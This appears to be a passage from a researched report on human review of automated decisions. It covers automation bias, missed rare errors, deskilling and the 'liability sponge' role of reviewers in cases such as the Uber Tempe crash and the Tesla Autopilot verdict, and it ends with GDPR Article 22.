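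The warning made no visible difference to how much people relied on the AI. Deciders followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither very much, choosing the applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55% of the time. Without AI, deciders tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but the nationality bias remained. The generic AI led deciders to discriminate against both women and Italians.

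Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most of their deciders would have earned more by obeying the AI every time. But a discriminatory system can do harm even when people don't always follow its advice. If the advice changes only a few choices in a hundred, always in the same direction, it can still reverse how a group fares on average, while each decider remembers having used their own judgement.

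The pay scheme gave people little reason to correct the discrimination. Deciders earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, and in the researchers' checks the generic AI had predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (91% against 85% for hiring). Someone who overrode the generic AI to be fair could therefore expect to lose money. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions is relevant because these overseers knew about the fault and could correct it, but nobody had told them that this was their job.

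### Long watches and rare mistakes

Attention fails even when nobody is deferring to a machine. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) discussed this in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants and aircraft that much of the later research builds on. She cited earlier studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm must do it, and asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Managers sometimes have operators log readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

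Loss of vigilance is mostly a risk for a person on the loop, who watches events that pass whether or not she is looking. Someone reviewing a benefits claim can take as long as she needs. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments, where the signal soon vanishes, and medical screening, where an expert can study an image for as long as she likes. But people also miss things in images that stay in view, and they miss a larger share of them when there are fewer to find.

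Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), using a simulated airport baggage screening task.

| Share of images containing a target | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 7% |
| 10% | about 16% |
| 1% | about 30% |

The targets were no harder to see when they were rare. If benefits reviewers behaved like these volunteers, a 5% error rate would fall between the last two rows, and they would miss between 5 and 9 of the 30 mistakes each day.

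According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when these appear in a tenth of images or fewer, and studies have recorded miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The figures for radiologists and screeners do not measure the effect of rarity alone, because a tumour may be faint and a weapon may be well hidden. The experiments cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* are better evidence that training does not prevent the effect, because they found that trained radiologists and American airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare.

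Habit seems to be part of the cause. Someone who has correctly answered "nothing there" a hundred times in a row answers faster the next time, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that they may answer before finishing the search. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses of rare targets mainly to lapses of attention. They had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and tracked how often participants' minds wandered.

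Slowing people down did not help them find more rare targets when Wolfe and colleagues later tried it. Nor did five of the six other changes they tested, including having two people search together. Inserting short bursts of trials with many targets, and telling people how they had done, did help, but it also produced more false alarms. The benefits office could therefore give its reviewers all the time they want and still have them miss a larger share of mistakes than they would if mistakes were common.

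### Skills that nobody uses

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that automation erodes the skills an operator needs when the machine fails. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. To take over, she needs to be able to run the process by hand and diagnose what has gone wrong. She used to practise both every day, but with the machine running the process, she no longer does. After some years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may be an inexperienced one. She also needs more skill than before, because she has to step in when something unusual is happening.

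The loss of skill may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. In the benefits office, a reviewer who decided claims for ten years before the software arrived can tell when a refusal looks odd, but a recruit who has only reviewed recommendations lacks the experience to do so, however long she spends on a file. Bainbridge added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

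The argument is plausible, but for a long time there was little evidence about AI. A colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provided some. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel during the examination. The researchers looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They compared the adenoma detection rate in the two periods. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

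The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after exposure to AI. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this drop, so it could have been anything from slight to severe. The odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after adjustment for other factors, including patients' age and sex.

This observational study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI or patients to be examined without it. Once the AI was available, the patients who had colonoscopies without it may have differed from earlier patients in ways other than age and sex. Busier schedules or a change in the reasons for referral could also have lowered the rate, and the study had no comparison centres without AI over the same months.

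Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time to forget how to do an examination they had done for years. They may have become used to waiting for the highlighted box on the screen and searched less actively without it. Budzyń and colleagues write of an effect on doctors' "behaviour", which could include this. A lost habit of searching should be quicker to restore than a lost skill. The study also measured how well doctors work alone, not how well they catch an AI's mistakes, though a doctor who finds fewer adenomas seems unlikely to be better at noticing those the AI has missed.

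### Are people and machines better together?

Organisations that add a reviewer to a system usually expect the pair to do better than the system alone. In 2019 the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen published an early test of this, *Disparate Interactions*. They had online workers use a risk score to help predict how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial. The workers' predictions were less accurate than the score, although they could have copied it. The workers also could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were.

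Many similar experiments followed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 of them, from 2020 to 2023, in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of existing studies. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126, and yielded 370 comparisons. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, the meta-analysis used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

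| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Human and AI together, against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

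AI helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The pair did better than either alone only where the human was the stronger of the two. In more than 95% of the combinations, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the benefits reviewer does. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at telling when to rely on it.

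They illustrate this with an earlier experiment that gave similar participants different tasks, using the same screen layout and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time, which rose to 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI's own accuracy. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Across the whole set of studies, showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

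Results varied widely around the averages, and the meta-analysis could not explain most of the variation. Researchers also chose the tasks, which may not resemble the ways organisations use AI. Average accuracy is also an imperfect measure of a safeguard because it counts all errors equally. Most organisations would want a reviewer who stopped one disastrous decision, even if she wrongly changed ten trivial ones and so lowered the accuracy score.

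Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The negative result comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

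The newer analysis gives less support to the idea that human-AI pairs gain when the human is stronger. In those cases, comparing the pair with the human alone is the same as comparing it with the better of the two, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no broad advantage in that comparison. They did, however, find better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. Unlike in the 2024 analysis, explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, although none of these patterns proves a cause.

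AI agents did most of the work for this second synthesis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they regard as only a sanity check. Another AI, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions based on the full papers. The result deserves some trust mainly because it agrees with the earlier synthesis, which people compiled by hand.

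### Why a more accurate system can be harder to oversee

If the software improves, the reviewer's task gets harder in a way that simple arithmetic can show. Let *e* be the software's error rate and *d* the reviewer's detection rate. Let *f* be her false override rate, the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly changes. The share of decisions that end up right is

(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ed*.

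Without her it would be 1 − *e*. She therefore improves the results only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which we can rewrite as

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

When the software is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer will change more wrong recommendations than right ones only if she is more than 19 times as likely to change any given wrong recommendation as any given right one. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

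A reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes and wrongly changes 4% of correct recommendations can help or harm claimants, depending on how often the software is wrong. If it is wrong 10% of the time, she corrects 36 of the day's 60 mistakes and introduces about 22, so the claimants gain. With the office's present software, she corrects 18 of 30 and introduces about 23, so the claimants would be better off without her. Something like this happened in the first block of the heart-sound experiment, where the AI alone was right 90% of the time, but the final decisions were right only 81% of the time when people could overrule it. If those participants caught all of the AI's mistakes, they must have reversed about a fifth of its correct recommendations.

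A reviewer who learns that the software is seldom wrong can stop doing this damage by demanding stronger evidence before she objects, but she will then miss more real mistakes. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, quantifies this trade-off. Suppose the strength of the evidence against a recommendation follows a bell curve across files, centred three standard deviations higher for wrong recommendations than for right ones. To minimise her total mistakes, she should object only when the evidence is at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely for a wrong recommendation as for a right one, where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong.

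| Software's error rate | Wrong recommendations in 600 | Share she misses | Mistakes she lets through | Correct decisions she spoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 7% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 60 | 22% | 13 | 7 |
| 5% | 30 | 30% | 9 | 4 |
| 1% | 6 | 51% | 3 | 1 |

This imaginary reviewer never tires and makes the best use of what she sees, but she misses half of the rare mistakes. Part of the low-prevalence effect may therefore be a sensible adjustment to how rarely objections are right. The volunteers in the 2005 experiment adjusted less than she would, missing 30% of targets at a prevalence of 1%. The adjustment is sensible only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the office considers a missed mistake 19 times as bad as a spoiled decision, its reviewer should object at a 5% error rate as readily as if half of the recommendations were wrong.

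The bottom row is still the best for claimants, who suffer about 4 wrong decisions a day in total, compared with 13 when the software is wrong 5% of the time. But the office still spends 120 hours a day on full reviews, which is just under 6 hours for each mistake caught at a 5% error rate and about 41 hours at 1%. A manager looking for savings would have a strong argument for cutting the reviews.

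The danger comes when a very accurate system suddenly gets worse. If an update made the software wrong half the time, and a reviewer kept demanding as much evidence as she had learned to when it was wrong 1% of the time, she would miss about 154 of the 300 mistakes on the first day. If she knew about the change, she would miss about 20. She might adjust during the day, but most people in the heart-sound experiment did not notice when accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

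Accuracy also makes the other problems worse, because people trust the software more and reviewers get less practice at finding faults. *The oversight paradox* even argues that the risk to oversight rises with the system's capability. Bainbridge pointed out that if an organisation installs a machine because its judgement is better than a person's, and then asks a person to check that judgement, it is unclear whose answer should count when they disagree.

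### From the laboratory to trained staff

Most of this evidence comes from experiments that lasted an hour or two, and many of them used students or online workers. Experience seems to help, as it reduced the loss caused by a wrong mammogram suggestion from 60 percentage points to 37. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their newer synthesis that online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did, so studies that rely on them may understate what professionals can do. Schlicker and colleagues report that experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, but with only 11 experienced physicians they were unlikely to detect anything but a large difference.

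Catching a system's mistakes is in some ways easier in a laboratory than in real work. Participants had no queue and no other patients to think about. The systems were also wrong far more often than a real product should be, 30% of the time for most of the mammogram experiment, and people find frequent errors more easily than rare ones. In other ways the laboratory is harder. Doctors in the heart-sound study had no patient to examine, could not ask a colleague, and got no feedback during the task on whether they were right. A real department would also probably hear complaints about software that was wrong every time.

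*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that researchers in this field tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their own solutions would work without it. An experiment that lets people answer only "normal" or "abnormal" cannot capture other useful responses they might give, such as asking for a second recording because the sound and picture do not match.

The direction of these results is therefore more likely to carry over than their size. Wrong advice made trained radiologists more likely to give wrong answers, and trained screeners missed rare targets, as volunteers did. It is much less safe to assume that benefits reviewers will catch 45% of mistakes because very experienced radiologists did. The experiments used images, sounds and short profiles of applicants, whereas a benefits file may contain thirty pages of letters and payslips that contradict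 one another. A caseworker who reads them has more chances than a radiologist to notice that the software is wrong, but also more material in which to miss the evidence.

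## How does avoiding liability keep people in charge in name only?

The benefits office pays reviewers who miss most of the system's mistakes. It could give them more time to make decisions more accurate, or save money by letting the software decide by itself. It does neither, because a reviewer's signature is useful to the office whether or not the recommendation is right. The office can tell a claimant, a journalist or a judge that a person makes every decision, and it has someone to name when a decision goes wrong.

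### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe nine jobs that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a person to take part in an automated decision. They complain that lawmakers rarely specify which job they mean. The last column of the table below applies their list to a reviewer who signs without reading.

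| Role | What the person is there to do | Can an unread signature do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Put right factual mistakes, bias, and decisions that do not fit the individual case | No |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Only if the breakdown is obvious |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | Only by making them up afterwards |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as more than a data record | Hardly |
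| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Yes |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Yes, a little |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a human | Yes |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who use it | Often |

A legislature may require a human in the loop to correct errors, but get one who does several other jobs instead. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins. Some of these other jobs are useful even if the human corrects nothing. For example, a regulator might require human approval of individual trades because people are slow, which would reduce the advantage of high-frequency trading.

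They consider the accountability role legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. But an organisation can also give the role to someone who has none of these. They call such a person a "liability sponge", a phrase from the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang, because she absorbs lawsuits, professional sanctions and public anger that would otherwise reach someone else.

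### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology in a similar way. People blame an operator who had only limited control over what happened, while the system and those who designed and bought it keep their reputations.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly without the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. Neither junior pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed while the other pulled. The angle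 of the wings then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

The French investigators listed a combination of causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news outlets led with the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". Elish agrees that the pilots made errors. She accepts that they had enough information to react, and that recovery was easy in theory for the first minute or more, before confusion in the cockpit left them helpless. But she objects that the story of their error left out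 the people who had shaped their situation.

Her most useful point for other settings concerns certification. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure is counted as the pilot's. The benefits office's contract with its supplier could have the same effect. If the software only makes recommendations under that contract, every wrong refusal is by definition the reviewer's mistake.

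Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits and headlines focused on the manufacturer and its software. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the fault, and that the technicians could not have known the machine was malfunctioning. She expects operators to become moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents.

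Elish studied how the press and public assign blame, mostly in the United States, and she chose accidents that illustrate her idea, so her examples can't show how common the pattern is or whether it leads to penalties. Crootof and colleagues describe a case in which it did. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed several safeguards. The notice showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same system to its destroyers.

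### Green's case against oversight policies

Governments now adopt rules that make human oversight a condition of using an algorithm. Ben Green, whose experiment with Yiling Chen found that people used a risk score badly, surveyed 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He concludes that they do more to protect agencies than the public.

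1. Policies let governments use algorithms that may be inaccurate, biased or inflexible, on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. This condition protects the public only if the person can catch what the algorithm gets wrong.
3. Most of the evidence indicates that people cannot do so reliably. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and do not improve much with training or explanations.
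4. The condition therefore leaves most of the harm in place, but makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt.
5. When harm follows, the agency and its supplier can point to the person who was supposed to prevent it.

The policies set three kinds of condition, and Green finds all three inadequate. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, which an agency can get around by involving a person only nominally. Others require that officials keep their discretion, but American judges who depart from risk scores often do so to detain people whom the score would release, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines the term.

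Green illustrates the fourth step with a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and still has the flaws that worried the court if it does.

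For the fifth step he describes how Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called the investigative work "sloppy" and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the suppliers had decided that detectives should use it. Austria's employment service uses a milder version of the same defence. It praises its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics object, it calls the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff must review.

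The third premise is the easiest to attack, because the evidence better supports the claim that human overseers are unreliable than the claim that they are unable to do the job. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, at first often with no human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is a dreadful error rate, but it is hard to believe that the reviewers contributed nothing. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and he calls it an open question how far research could improve oversight.

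The fifth step would hold even if the third failed, because Green argues that even good overseers would draw attention away from the leaders who chose the system. He adds that effective oversight would make an unjust algorithm harder to oppose. This is persuasive for uses that would be wrong however accurate the system was, as he believes police facial recognition is. It is less persuasive for a benefits office, where the public would have good reason to object less to the software if reviewers caught its mistakes.

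### How blame changes the reviewer's decision

Being the person to blame also affects what a reviewer does with a doubtful file. Suppose that wrongly overriding the software costs her *K*, in reprimands, lost pay or worry, and wrongly accepting its recommendation costs her *k*. She has looked at a file and thinks there is a chance *p* that the software is wrong. Overriding then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*K*, and accepting has an expected cost of *pk*. Overriding is cheaper for her only if

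*p* > *K*/(*K* + *k*).

If the penalty for wrongly overriding the software is the same as the penalty for wrongly approving its decision, a self-interested reviewer should override whenever the software is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a wrong override (*K*) is 9 and the penalty for a wrong approval (*k*) is 1, she should override only when she is more than 90% sure the software is wrong. If she is 80% sure that a refusal is wrong, she will therefore sign it.

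The value of *k* can be low even where she is formally liable for everything she signs. She alone is blamed for a wrong override, but she shares the blame for a wrong acceptance with the software and everyone who trusted it, and only if someone discovers the mistake. If both mistakes carry a penalty of 9, but only one wrong acceptance in nine is discovered, *k* is 1. If wrong acceptances were discovered only through appeals, and people appealed as rarely as the nH Predict plaintiffs allege, she would have to be 99.8% sure the software was wrong before it was in her interest to override it.

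The tireless reviewer from the signal detection example shows how this affects claimants. She reads every file, and 30 of the day's 600 recommendations are wrong, but she now tries to minimise her own expected liability rather than the number of mistakes.

| What the two mistakes cost her | How sure she must be to override | Mistakes she lets through | Correct decisions she spoils | Wrong decisions in total |
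|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong override costs nine times as much | 90% | 18 | Fewer than 1 | 18 |
| Both cost the same | 50% | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| A wrong acceptance costs nine times as much | 10% | 3 | 23 | 26 |

The bottom row shows what might happen if an office reacted to a scandal by punishing every mistake a reviewer let through. The reviewer would reverse recommendations on slight suspicion, and almost as many of the day's decisions would be wrong as if nobody had reviewed them.

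Some overseers face heavy blame whichever way they decide. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes social workers who use predictive algorithms in child welfare and housing. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy occurs, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Multiplying *K* and *k* by the same factor does not change *K*/(*K* + *k*), so increasing both punishments proportionally does not help them decide whether to override the algorithm.

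Lopsided blame does not explain every failure to object. If the Detroit detective had known that the system was wrong 96% of the time, he should have rejected a match with no supporting evidence, even if he objected only when at least 90% sure that a match was wrong. Either he did not know the figure, or he trusted the match for other reasons.

### The Home Office's recommendations

Even without punishing anyone, an organisation can discourage overrides by making them more work. The British Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants officials should consider for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The training materials mention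 deportations and immigration bail conditions. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

The explanation costs the official something even when the rejection is right. If we call this cost *c*, rejecting a recommendation pays only when

*p* > (*K* + *c*)/(*K* + *k*).

With *K* at 9 and *k* at 1, an explanation that places a burden of 0.5 on her raises the threshold from 90% to 95%. If the burden is 1, she never gains by rejecting anything, however sure she is. The different time limits also make rejection less likely, because an official who accepts too hastily has less time to correct the mistake.

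In a document from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, the Home Office says that staff may accept or reject each recommendation, that they have no targets for either, and that IPIC does not make automated decisions. Even if all of this is true, a reviewer who is free to disagree and has no quota can still find it easier to agree. Lawyers for affected migrants say, in a statement published by Privacy International, that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons.

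A department that records why its staff disagree with a tool can find out what the tool gets wrong, and written reasons might have exposed the pattern among American judges. But to find out whether officials are thinking, it needs reasons for acceptances too. The disclosed rules show that officials have an incentive to accept recommendations, but not how often they act on it. Establishing that would require figures on how many recommendations they accept and how many of those were wrong.

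### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. She had a working brake and steering wheel but was looking down until just before the impact.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, published a preliminary report two months later. According to Elish, it described how Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person. The car, a Volvo, had built-in automatic braking that would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber disabled this whenever its own software was driving. Uber's software was not set up to brake hard in an emergency or to warn the driver that she needed to, so she had to notice the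 danger and brake herself.

In its final report, in November 2019, the board concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed its safety risks inadequately, supervised its drivers ineffectively, and done too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

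Only the driver was prosecuted. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, and prosecutors later found no basis for charging the company. As Htin recounts, Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while the driver was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

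Htin calls her a liability sponge and treats her distraction as an example of how people lose vigilance when they have nothing to do. That is too generous, because streaming a television programme, as police said she was doing, is not the same as letting one's mind wander. The board thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and she had more control than the Air France pilots did in their last minutes. But her fault doesn't reduce Uber's. The company knew it had disabled the Volvo's braking, and it chose to make one bored person the last protection for anyone crossing the road. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues more generally that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility accordingly, without scapegoating.

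### A jury that divided the blame

Unlike a criminal charge against one person, a civil case allows a jury to divide blame. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

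iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible for a pedestrian's death. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The jury put most of the fault on someone else but still made Tesla pay for its part.

A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Ta Nea's *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026), a Greek newspaper report from February. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to set the verdict aside, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million.

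The appeal has become a dispute about whether a driver's recklessness excuses the maker. A manufacturers' association argued in August that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce said that the verdict could discourage innovation, in a brief that Kang covered in July. The victims' side replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Most recently, in November, Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

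The two crashes differ in ways that limit comparison. McGee was a customer driving a car sold to the public, while the driver in Tempe was working in a test vehicle, and Uber settled before a jury could assign it a percentage of the fault. Both drivers were looking away when the software failed to stop the car. The Miami verdict shows that a distracted driver does not always take all the blame, at least when victims can afford years of litigation and jurors see evidence about the design. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, which fits Elish's view that people most easily blame the operator in the first days after an accident.

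### When liability makes people careful

There is a reasonable argument for putting someone's name on every decision. People take more care when they will be held responsible for their mistakes, and a victim needs somebody to sue. If nobody in particular answers for a decision, everyone involved can assume that someone else has checked it.

If a full reading always reveals whether the software is right, reading a file that the reviewer would otherwise have signed saves her an expected loss of *pk*, where *p* is the software's error rate and *k* is her loss from a wrong acceptance. With a 5% error rate and *k* at 1, that is only 0.05, and she may not think it worth 12 minutes. If a new rule raised *k* to 20, the saving would be 1. Liability for wrong acceptances can therefore make her more careful, provided that people find them. Punishing wrong overrides adds nothing to the value of a perfect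 reading and makes an imperfect one less useful to her.

The reviewer can respond only if she has the time. Under the Learned Hand formula, the American courts' usual test for negligence, which Htin applies to AI, someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that a reviewer costs the benefits office $30 an hour and that each wrong decision does $1,000 of damage. Full reviews of all 600 claims would cost $3,600 a day. If they caught only half of the 30 mistakes and introduced no new ones, they would prevent $15,000 of damage, so by this test the office is negligent if it does not pay for them. The reviewer can't take that precaution herself, because it would require 120 hours of work in one day.

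Htin makes a similar point about doctors. If a hospital buys software because it detects tumours that no human can see, a doctor cannot check its findings by looking harder. Htin would place more of the duty on the hospital, which can design the doctor's job and train her to handle failures, and on the developer, which can build a system that people can check. This follows an old principle in law and economics that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

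Personal liability makes most sense for someone who has the power, information, judgment and time that Crootof and colleagues list. Their example is a doctor whose software gives her information to weigh but leaves the decision to her. If she has twenty minutes with the patient and may ignore the software without penalty, making her liable for the diagnosis gives her a reason to think about it. The benefits reviewer would come closer to this position if she could leave a claim unsigned without being disciplined for delaying the queue. The office's director is already in that position, with the power to hire more reviewers, slow the software down or stop using it. If only the reviewer is liable, the director can respond to a wrong refusal more cheaply by replacing her and giving the next reviewer the same 48 seconds.

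## When does the law count human involvement as real?

In the European Union and Britain, a claimant who suspects that nobody read her file would have some law to rely on if she asked a court to rule that the reviewer's signature doesn't count. Data protection law limits the decisions that organisations may leave to machines alone, so courts have had to work out when a person's part in a decision is only for show. Newer laws on AI and self-driving vehicles set out what overseers must be able to do, or relieve them of the job.

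### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit plainly has such an effect. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) said that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

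The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must then be able to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. A legislature could therefore let a benefits office refuse claims without a reviewer, provided that claimants could have a person review the refusal. Manheim and Homewood would class that later review as oversight rather than control.

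Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, which gives organisations a reason to add someone who only signs. Green criticises this loophole. Guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators try to close it by requiring that human involvement be meaningful and not merely symbolic, and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

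Authority corresponds to causal power in the scheme of Sterz and colleagues, and competence to part of epistemic access. The benefits reviewer has both authority and competence, but she lacks time, which neither term clearly covers. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that the person should decide on the basis of all relevant data. The reviewer would fail that test on every file she signed without reading.

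### When a score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA case, began when a lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. The agency disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection regulator in Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

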